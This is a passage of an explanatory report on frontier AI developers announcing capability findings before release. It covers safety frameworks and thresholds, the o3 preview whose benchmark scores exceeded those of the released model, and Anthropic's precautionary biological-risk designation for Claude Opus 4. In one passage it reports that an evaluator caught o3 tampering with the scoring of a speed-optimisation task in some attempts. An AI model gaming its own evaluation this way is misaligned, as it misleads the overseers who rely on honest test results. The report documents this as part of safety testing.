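# Voluntary announcements of frontier AI capability findings before release, 2024 to 2026

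## What counts as a voluntary announcement of a capability finding before release?

A developer of frontier AI makes a voluntary announcement before release when it tells the public about a capability finding before ordinary customers can use the model, and no law clearly requires it to do so. A capability finding is a conclusion, based on testing, that a model can do something new or has reached a stated level of danger. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

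AI companies have voluntarily announced capability findings before release several times since late 2024. OpenAI showed test scores for its o3 model in December 2024, months before customers could use it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each warned that their models might help people make biological weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model still in preparation, might be capable of the most serious class of cyberattack defined in the company's rules. Companies have also published research results from models that nobody outside the company can use.

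A confidential report to a government falls outside the definition. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers give evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, other developers and independent experts, and give details of upcoming training runs to governments alone. Officials could act on that information, but the public might never learn of it. Announcements made on release day, such as Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4, are borderline, but they are included because the developer still chose to declare a danger that it had not confirmed.

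### From training to release

During a training run, computers adjust a model's billions of numerical weights, first on a huge body of text and other data and then on tasks that reward good answers. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run so that testing can begin before it ends.

Internal tests produce most of the formal findings. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated evaluations, each with a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have become dangerous. If the results warrant a closer look, the company can add slower work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The testers use a version that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities,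 because people keep finding better ways to use a model after testing.

Internal deployment comes next, or overlaps with testing. Staff use the model on the company's own code and research, and may find abilities that nobody had tested for. This stage can last a long time, and some models never leave it. Others move to restricted access, where selected outside organisations such as government testers or security firms can use the model. Release follows when the general public or paying customers get access.

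The public usually learns of a finding at the last of these steps. When developers release a model, they typically publish a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI committed to publishing test results "for major deployments", which doesn't require it to publish results for a model it is only testing or using in-house. The company can therefore wait weeks or months to disclose a finding made midway through training without breaking this commitment.

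### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both started with the rule that if a model reaches a given capability threshold, the company must have certain protections in place before going further.

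Early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model with the baseline protections, ASL-2, if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. A model past a threshold needed the stricter ASL-3 protections. When Anthropic first activated ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4, it said these protections were meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, and to block users who want extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

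The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 2026 has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two concern biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and the higher one concerns novel weapons of that type. The third covers AI systems with enough autonomy and access to sabotage the organisations that rely on them. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic would consider it reached if, for example, its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost.

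OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet determined what safeguards a Critical model would need, and wrote that it would halt further development until it had.

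Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold takes judgement. At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results with other evidence and recommends a decision, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The wording of the thresholds is also open to argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. In a February 2026 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to rule out one of its research-automation thresholds with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked.

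Companies have dealt with this uncertainty through precautionary designation, which means treating a model as having crossed a threshold because they cannot show that it hasn't. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI took a similar step with Astra in August 2026, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* declared the model Critical without qualification.

The frameworks cover safeguards in much more detail than when to tell the public. Anthropic goes further than OpenAI. It commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or from automated research, and that those risks significantly exceed those of any model it has already analysed in public. This self-imposed disclosure duty does not depend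 on release, but it excludes biological weapons and cyberattack, the two dangers behind the best-known announcements of 2025 and 2026.

### Scores, designations and research results

Announcements of capability findings come in three kinds, and they differ in what an outsider can do with them.

A benchmark score is the model's result on a fixed set of problems. Scores are precise and easy to compare, and companies readily publish good ones because they help sell the product. But a score may not match the performance customers get, because the developer may have used far more computing power on the test than any customer will, or tested a version that it later changed. Nobody can rerun the test without access to the model.

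A threshold designation is a developer's judgement, under its own safety framework, that a model has reached or may have reached a given level of danger. The designation triggers safeguards and alarms customers and officials, so the developer has a reason to avoid making one. That makes it more believable, but a reputation for dangerous power can also be good advertising. Outsiders usually see only the verdict and a summary of the evidence, and have to trust the developer about the rest.

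To announce a research result, the developer publishes something the model produced, such as a mathematical proof. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, but they can't easily tell how much of the work the model did alone, how many attempts failed, or what the result implies about the model's other abilities.

### The proposal of October 2024

In October 2024, shortly before the first of these cases, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay in Time that provided a standard for judging them all, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball was then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and now ran the AI Futures Project. The two still disagreed about SB 1047, a contested AI safety bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed in September.

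Ball and Kokotajlo argued that the most advanced AI research happens inside a few companies, which publish little of it. These companies say democratic deliberation should settle AI policy, but citizens cannot deliberate about systems they have never heard of. An uninformed public might support harmful laws or fail to act when it should. Ball and Kokotajlo also thought it conceivable that a company could build a system of world-changing ability almost entirely in secret, with only the company and perhaps the top of the American government knowing about it. They considered such a concentration of power incompatible with a republic.

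Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures. Three concern the goals that developers train their models to follow, the developers' arguments that their models are safe, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The other, which is the most relevant here, is disclosure of capabilities still in development. The public would be told when a developer first observes that a model has reached a novel and major capability, "as measured by the lab's own safety plan". The company would share only that the model had reached the capability, and could keep its methods private. The federal AI Safety Institute might relay the news, in which case the company could stay unnamed. Ball and Kokotajlo offered each measure as either public policy or a voluntary commitment, so a company could have adopted this one immediately.

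The proposal is a useful yardstick for later announcements because it measures time from when the developer first observes a capability, rather than from release, as is usual. It also requires very little of developers, which makes it harder for them to cite trade secrets as a reason for not meeting it.

The proposal also has gaps, which affect the later cases. "First observes" suggests a single moment, but evidence about a model usually builds up over days or weeks of testing. Read strictly, the proposal does not cover precautionary designations, because a developer that merely cannot rule out a capability has not observed it. The test also depends on the company's own safety plan, so the company decides what counts. A finding about hacking would count at OpenAI, which has a cyber threshold, but not at Anthropic under the July 2026 policy, however alarming the finding was. Benchmark scores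 and mathematical proofs mostly fall outside the proposal too, unless they show that a model has crossed a threshold such as the one for AI self-improvement. Anonymity would offer little protection because there are so few frontier developers. It is sensible to apply the proposal according to its purpose, which was for the public to learn of a major new ability roughly when the developer does.

### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

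An announcement is most clearly voluntary when the developer has made no promises about the finding, nobody else is about to reveal it, and the developer announces it because it sees some benefit to itself or to others.

A company's own policy somewhat limits its choice about whether to announce a finding. If Anthropic makes a finding that falls under its 30-day rule, staying silent would break its commitment. It could change the rule, however, and it issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. By 2026 Anthropic had separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It declined to commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, arguing that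 if one careful company paused, the least careful could set the pace.

OpenAI has loosened its rules as well. It previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, after the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's conditions for adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival include publicly acknowledging the change and keeping its own protections stronger than the rival's. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework again. Such promises still have some force because critics can see when a company withdraws them. Anthropic has committed to publishing each revision of its own rules by the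 day it takes effect, with a log of the changes.

Public pledges are harder to drop quietly, since the company has made them alongside others and in front of governments. In July 2023 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) applies this commitment to "all new significant model releases", and the innovation-policy group SSTI uses the phrase "public releases". Under either wording the duty arises at release, so a signatory could use a remarkable model internally for a year without reporting on it and still keep the pledge.

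At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised to disclose how they applied these frameworks, except where disclosure would raise the risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. The promises helped spread frameworks across the industry, but they set no deadline for announcing that a particular model had crossed a threshold.

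Once a finding has leaked to a journalist or an outside researcher, the company can still choose its words, but it no longer controls the timing, and its statement shows little about what it would have done without the leak.

The law may also influence voluntary announcements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes some practices that go beyond legal requirements. A company in that position may announce a finding early because it expects to have to report something later, or because it hopes to show legislators that they don't need to require more. GovAI, in turn, credits the companies' frameworks with serving as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE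 Act and the EU's AI Act.

Several of these pressures can act on one announcement. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised public results only for major deployments, so its August 2026 announcement about Astra went beyond that promise. But the company also had state and European rules to consider at the time.

### Five questions for each case

Five questions show how close an announcement came to what Ball and Kokotajlo asked for, and how much credit the developer's own choice deserves.

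1. How long had the developer known? The reporting lag is the number of days between reaching a finding internally and announcing it. Companies rarely give the earlier date. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the notice about Astra, is unusually exact: the company reached its conclusion "last night", after evaluations over the previous few days. That makes the lag one day from the conclusion and a few more from the first evidence. Nobody can measure the lag for a finding that never came out, so the known figures probably flatter the industry.

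2. How much warning did the public get? The lead time runs from the announcement to the release of the model. It is the period in which defenders can fix software, officials can ask questions and critics can object. For a system card published on release day it is zero, and for a model the company never releases it has no end point.

3. What did the developer disclose? Ball and Kokotajlo wanted only the bare fact. A score, a description of the tests or the evidence behind a designation gives outsiders more to work with, though details of a new way to attack software or make a pathogen could do harm in themselves.

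4. Who could check it? An independent check means a test or review by a body the developer does not control. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation of capabilities when the company thinks a deployment warrants it and finds it feasible. Anthropic binds itself to a full outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a model past its automated-research threshold and omits information that outsiders would need, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, asks for a review. Access has since widened at OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, can examine selected models that include some unreleased ones. An evaluator admitted by contract still depends on the developer for what it sees.

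5. What obliged the developer to speak? The answer may be nothing at all, its own policy, a pledge, a leak or a law, and often a mixture. The wording of the promise in force on the day matters more here than the company's later account of its motives, because a developer that was already bound to publish within a month has shown less by publishing than one that could have stayed silent.

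## What did OpenAI's o3 preview reveal, and did it match the model that was released?

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI published test scores for o3, a model it had not yet released. The scores suggested that AI systems had become much better at hard reasoning problems within a few months. On 16 April 2025, 117 days later, OpenAI released a different model under the same name. The released model did far worse on the two tests that had attracted the most attention.

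o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1, three months before the preview, and it skipped the name o2 because a British telecoms company uses it. Reasoning models usually do better when they have longer to work on a problem. A score therefore depends heavily on test-time compute, the computing power that a model uses while answering.

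### The preview and the release

OpenAI announced o3 on the last day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of product launches that Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, called "a marketing blitz timed to the holiday season". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mark Chen, its head of research, presented the results in a livestream of about twenty minutes. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) recorded the scores in *Live blog* as they appeared. o3 scored 96.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 83.3% for o1, and 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 78% for o1. Its competitive programming rating was 2727, compared with 1891 for o1.

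OpenAI described the scores as results for "an early version" of o3 in its posts that day, which appear in LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024). Altman said the company planned to launch o3-mini, a smaller and faster version, around the end of January, and the full o3 shortly after.

OpenAI also invited outside researchers to apply to test the models for safety. In *Early access for safety testing*, it suggested that they design new tests for dangerous abilities or demonstrate how a reasoning model could cause serious harm. Applications closed on 10 January. Testers would get o3-mini first and o3 later. The programme gave outsiders no say over the release. OpenAI described it as an addition to its formal safety testing, and under its *Early Access Terms* (2024) it could withdraw access without notice. Testers did not have to report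 anything back.

OpenAI did not publish a system card for o3 in December. Its page for the twelve days lists system cards for o1 and the video generator Sora, but for o3 it lists only the call for testers and a paper on training models to reason about safety rules. OpenAI also did not say whether o3 had reached any threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It may not have reached a conclusion, since outside safety testing had not begun. But OpenAI later wrote that it had run automated evaluations for dangerous capabilities throughout o3's training, so it probably had some relevant results by December.

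OpenAI published its risk findings piecemeal over the next four months. At the end of January it rated o3-mini Medium overall, the highest rating that allowed release on a scale that then ran from Low to Critical. On 25 February it published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), about a web research tool that ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI warned in the card that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan already had the tool, so some customers were using a form of o3 before the public had a safety report on it.

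OpenAI changed its plans for o3 twice. On 12 February Altman wrote that the company would "no longer ship o3 as a standalone model" and would build it into GPT-5 instead (reproduced in Willison, 2025). On 4 April he reversed that decision. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework on 15 April and released o3 the next day to paying ChatGPT users and developers. This time it published a full system card, in which it concluded that o3 was below the High threshold in all three of the framework's risk categories (OpenAI, 2025).

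### The ARC-AGI-1 scores

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the best GPT models improved only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. o1 reached 32% at its highest setting.

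ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested o3 on 100 puzzles that it keeps unpublished so that models cannot memorise the answers. OpenAI chose two levels of computing power. At the lower level, o3 made six separate attempts at each puzzle and scored 75.7%. At the higher level, it made 1,024 attempts at each, used about 172 times as much computing power, and scored 87.5%.

ARC Prize estimates that o3's higher score cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the lower score and about $5 for a person to solve one. The extra spending raised the score by only 12 percentage points. ARC Prize has revised its estimates more than once because OpenAI never sold the preview model and so never set a price for it. ARC Prize now uses the price of o3-pro, a version that OpenAI released in June 2025.

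ARC Prize independently checked o3's score but could not fully verify how the model achieved it. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and gave no further details. Training on those puzzles was legitimate, since they exist for that purpose and the test used different ones. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. It could also only speculate about how o3 searched for its answers.

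ARC Prize, which tested o3, was not fully independent of OpenAI either. Its president, Greg Kamradt, announced the result on OpenAI's livestream, and the two organisations planned to work together on future benchmarks. But ARC Prize's report included the costs, the caveats and examples of easy puzzles that o3 had failed. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of task. He expected o3 to score below 30% on the next version of the test.

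For the mathematics, science and programming scores, the public had only OpenAI's word.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to the problems

The most disputed of those scores came from FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. About a quarter of the problems are at the level of undergraduate courses or student olympiads, and another quarter resemble those a researcher meets early in a career. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems. OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3, and Chen said on the livestream that the model had needed "aggressive test-time compute settings" to reach that score.

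On the day of the preview, Epoch added a footnote to its benchmark paper, thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed only Epoch would use them. By January the affair had become what Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

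In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid for the work. It had asked for that permission before launching the benchmark in November and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

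Epoch also accepted some of the blame. Its contract had never barred it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but it had failed to tell many of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said it should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start. He also said OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

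Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the FrontierMath answers. The released model's low score is also evidence against this, at least for that model, since a model that had memorised the solutions should have done much better. But a developer with access to the problems can benefit without training on them, because its engineers can see which types of problem a model gets wrong and adjust their methods. OpenAI paid for the test, held most of the answers and marked its own model, so it cannot expect outsiders to treat the result as independent. In January 2026, Our World in Data's FrontierMath figures still carried a warning about OpenAI's funding of the test and access to it.

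### Why the released model scored lower

ARC Prize and Epoch both tested o3 within days of its release.

| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle; 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low effort; 53% at medium effort | ARC Prize, both times |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% | OpenAI in December, Epoch AI in April |

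At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives no official score for that setting. The model got 82% of those 37 right, but ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the puzzles a model finishes first tend to be the easy ones. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored below 3% at both low and medium effort, far below the 30% ceiling Chollet had predicted.

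OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it had released a different model from the preview model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller. It could work with images, which the preview model could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other everyday uses. Customers could not give it as much computing power as ARC Prize had used in December. OpenAI also said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, although the model's training data from the web probably included some of them.

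Outsiders can't measure how much each of these differences mattered, because they have no access to the preview model. The gap between its two December scores shows that computing power mattered, but it is hard to say how the model would have done with a single attempt at each puzzle, or without practice on the training set.

The gap between 75.7% and 41% or 53% shows how far the released model fell short of the demonstration, but it doesn't show that the December score was false. The word "low" is particularly misleading because it meant different things in the two tests. In December, the low-compute test allowed six attempts at each puzzle, at an estimated $26 per puzzle. In April, low effort was the setting with the least reasoning, and it cost little more than a dollar per puzzle even on ARC-AGI-2.

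OpenAI's o1 is a better baseline for judging the progress that reached customers, because they could use it. On ARC-AGI-1, the released o3 scored 53% at medium effort, 21 points above o1's best score of 32%. That was about half of the gain of almost 44 points that OpenAI had shown with the cheaper of the two December results.

The FrontierMath scores are also harder to compare because the problem set had changed. OpenAI's score came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290. A harder set could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI's 25% is about 45 correct answers, and Epoch's 10% is about 29. If the later set included all the earlier problems, the released model solved fewer of them than the preview had, regardless of which problems Epoch added.

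According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for o3, which matched what Epoch found in April. The 25% score was the maximum, reached with more computing power than customers would get. The released model therefore did about as well as OpenAI's lower score had indicated, but Chen gave the higher score in the livestream.

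Because the preview and the released model were both called o3, anyone who remembered the December scores could reasonably have expected the same scores from the product. Altman encouraged this expectation on 4 April when, as Voice of Nigeria's *OpenAI to Launch o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Amid Strategy Shift* reports, he said OpenAI had been able to "really improve on what we previewed for o3 in many ways". The released model may have improved on the preview in image handling or cost, but it did not improve on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI (2025) did not mention in its release post that it had changed the model since December. A developer could avoid this confusion by giving the preview a separate name, as ARC Prize later did with "o3-preview", and by publishing both sets of scores at release.

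Other announcements have raised the same difficulty. Around the time of o3's release, Meta admitted that it had promoted scores from a model version that developers could not get. In September 2026 OpenAI advertised a near-perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series. Fortune (2026) reported that the figure had risen from 98.6% in a draft to 99.99% in the published post. ARC Prize confirmed a score of 99.9%, but only when Astra ran in OpenAI-designed software with memory features. With ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored 62.7%.

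### How much warning did the preview give?

The case for the preview is that it told the public where AI was heading. In the autumn of 2024, there was a lot of talk that AI progress was slowing, because larger models seemed to be bringing smaller gains. The o3 scores showed that developers could also improve their models by training them to reason and giving them more time to think. ARC Prize told its readers to prepare for such systems to compete with human work fairly soon. Officials and researchers who took that seriously had almost four months to consider it before the release.

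When a system costs thousands of dollars per puzzle to run, its score is a poor guide to the products released that year but can be a good guide to later ones. Nobody could buy the system OpenAI previewed, but within two years customers could buy a better one for very little. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at 52 cents per puzzle, and QbitAI reported in September that Epoch had declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated.

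OpenAI also seems to have made the announcement voluntarily, since the White House commitments did not require one before release. The Information had reported the o3 name a day earlier, but ARC Prize must already have done its testing by then, so the leak is very unlikely to have prompted the announcement. OpenAI did have a commercial reason to publish impressive scores. It has never said when it first obtained them, so the reporting lag is unknown.

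The preview was much weaker as a warning about danger. Results on puzzles and mathematics problems could not show whether o3 would help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. In December OpenAI gave none of the threshold results that Ball and Kokotajlo had asked for. It later judged the released o3 to be below every High threshold, so it may have had nothing to announce. But the preview model was a different and probably more capable system, and OpenAI never published a threshold assessment of it.

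The system card in April contained the kind of information that had been missing. OpenAI reported that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled hacker. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour and a half. METR also caught o3 cheating. In one test, which asked o3 to make a program run faster, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. METR had 15 days to evaluate early versions of o3 and its smaller companion, o4-mini. OpenAI did not publish its summary of the results until the day the models went on sale.

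## Why did Anthropic and OpenAI declare biological risk before they were sure of it?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold for biology. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, though it had no proof of this. In June, OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for a user. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High.

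Proving that a model is dangerous takes much longer than finding evidence that it might be, so Anthropic and OpenAI put safeguards in place without waiting for proof.

### How a precautionary designation works

Anthropic's threshold concerned novices, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic compared what these people could do with the model, given funding and up to a year, to what they could have done with the online resources available in 2023. The fixed date matters because each new model might add little to the one before it, even if the total change since 2023 was large.

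Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices build a biological weapon without asking them to build one, so Anthropic relies on substitutes. Most are rule-out tests, which a dangerous model should pass. Anthropic can conclude that a model that fails is below the threshold, but a pass is much less informative, because a model can answer hard questions about viruses and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. To show that a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic needs rule-in tests, which set a higher bar and usually involve trials with human volunteers, making them slower and much harder to run.

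As models improve, they begin to pass the rule-out tests before anyone has completed a convincing rule-in test. In this situation, Anthropic's policy required the company to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. The company then had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic warned in a footnote that models might stay in this uncertain state for a substantial period.

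The argument for this rule is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to a harmless model, it spends more on computing and blocks some legitimate questions from biologists, but it can lift the safeguards later. If it releases a dangerous model without them, the result could be a pandemic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made this comparison in an interview with Perrigo for *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that most terrorist methods might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

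Anthropic also had a commercial reason. Its policy barred it from releasing a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards until they were ready, and Kaplan told Perrigo that the company did not want its customers to suffer. By preparing the safeguards early, Anthropic could release Opus 4 while it was still studying what the model could do.

### The tests on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged the model safe enough for ASL-2, but noted some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons and warned that future models might soon reach the threshold for stronger protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic then decided to put those protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted practice with them before it had to depend on them.

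The most direct evidence about Opus 4 came from a trial of uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model's help. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The group without Claude scored 25% on average. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each assisted score by the unassisted one. Uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5.

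Opus 4's result was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. There was reason for caution, because the groups were tiny and the average for Opus 4 had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the top of that margin, 76%, the uplift would have been about 3. However, every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude.

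Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average score of experts | Above the line |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
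| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Human level or better on three |
| Evading the checks on DNA orders | At least one workable design that evades several checks | No complete success |

Some of these results were more informative than others. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, so that test could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Opus 4 did slightly worse than earlier Claude models on the weapons questions, but Anthropic thought the human grading made those scores unreliable. The long virology tasks were more worrying because Opus 4 exceeded the upper threshold on one of them.

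Anthropic also relied on expert opinion. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps toward a weapon, but still made mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 required considerable judgement. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, too high for Anthropic to clear it on those tests. Anthropic still released it under ASL-2, because the experts and the uplift trial had found only modest gains. Outside readers might weigh the same results differently, but they would not have all of them, because Anthropic withheld some thresholds and scores as too sensitive to publish. It gave the complete assessment only to its outside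 testing partners.

### The safeguards and the announcement

The main new safeguard for Opus 4 was a set of constitutional classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also searched past conversations for signs of misuse and offered rewards to people who reported ways around the classifiers. Organisations it had vetted could apply for exemptions.

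Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect Opus 4's weights from theft. Employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights. Anthropic also began to limit the flow of data out of its secure systems, since a thief would have to move very large files to copy a model. It said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

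The public learned of the designation on the day of release. A scheduling error led TIME to publish Perrigo's article slightly before Anthropic's announcement. TIME took the article down and restored it at about 9:45 a.m. Pacific time, shortly after Anthropic posted its announcement. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, noticed that the restored article had a timestamp of 6:45 a.m. and suspected a mix-up over time zones. The early article probably did not force Anthropic to disclose anything, since Kaplan had given TIME interviews for it, including one earlier in May.

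That earlier interview also shows that Anthropic was finalising its safeguards before the public knew about them. Anthropic did not say when it concluded that it could not rule out the danger, so the reporting lag is unknown. But some time after February it had decided that its next leading model would have extra protection, and it could have announced that decision without revealing any test results. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal was meant to give the public such news when the company had it.

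Besides safeguards, Anthropic's policy required the company to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model, and to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections. Anthropic could not have released Opus 4 and hidden the designation without breaking its own rules, but those rules did not require it to tell the public anything before release. If it kept Opus 4 for limited use, it expected to share the test details with a government body rather than the public. Anthropic had some freedom over how much to explain, and it published more about its reasoning and tests than a summary required.

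### Did Anthropic break an earlier promise?

Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely, a freelance journalist, argued on the day of the release that Anthropic had abandoned this promise with little public notice.

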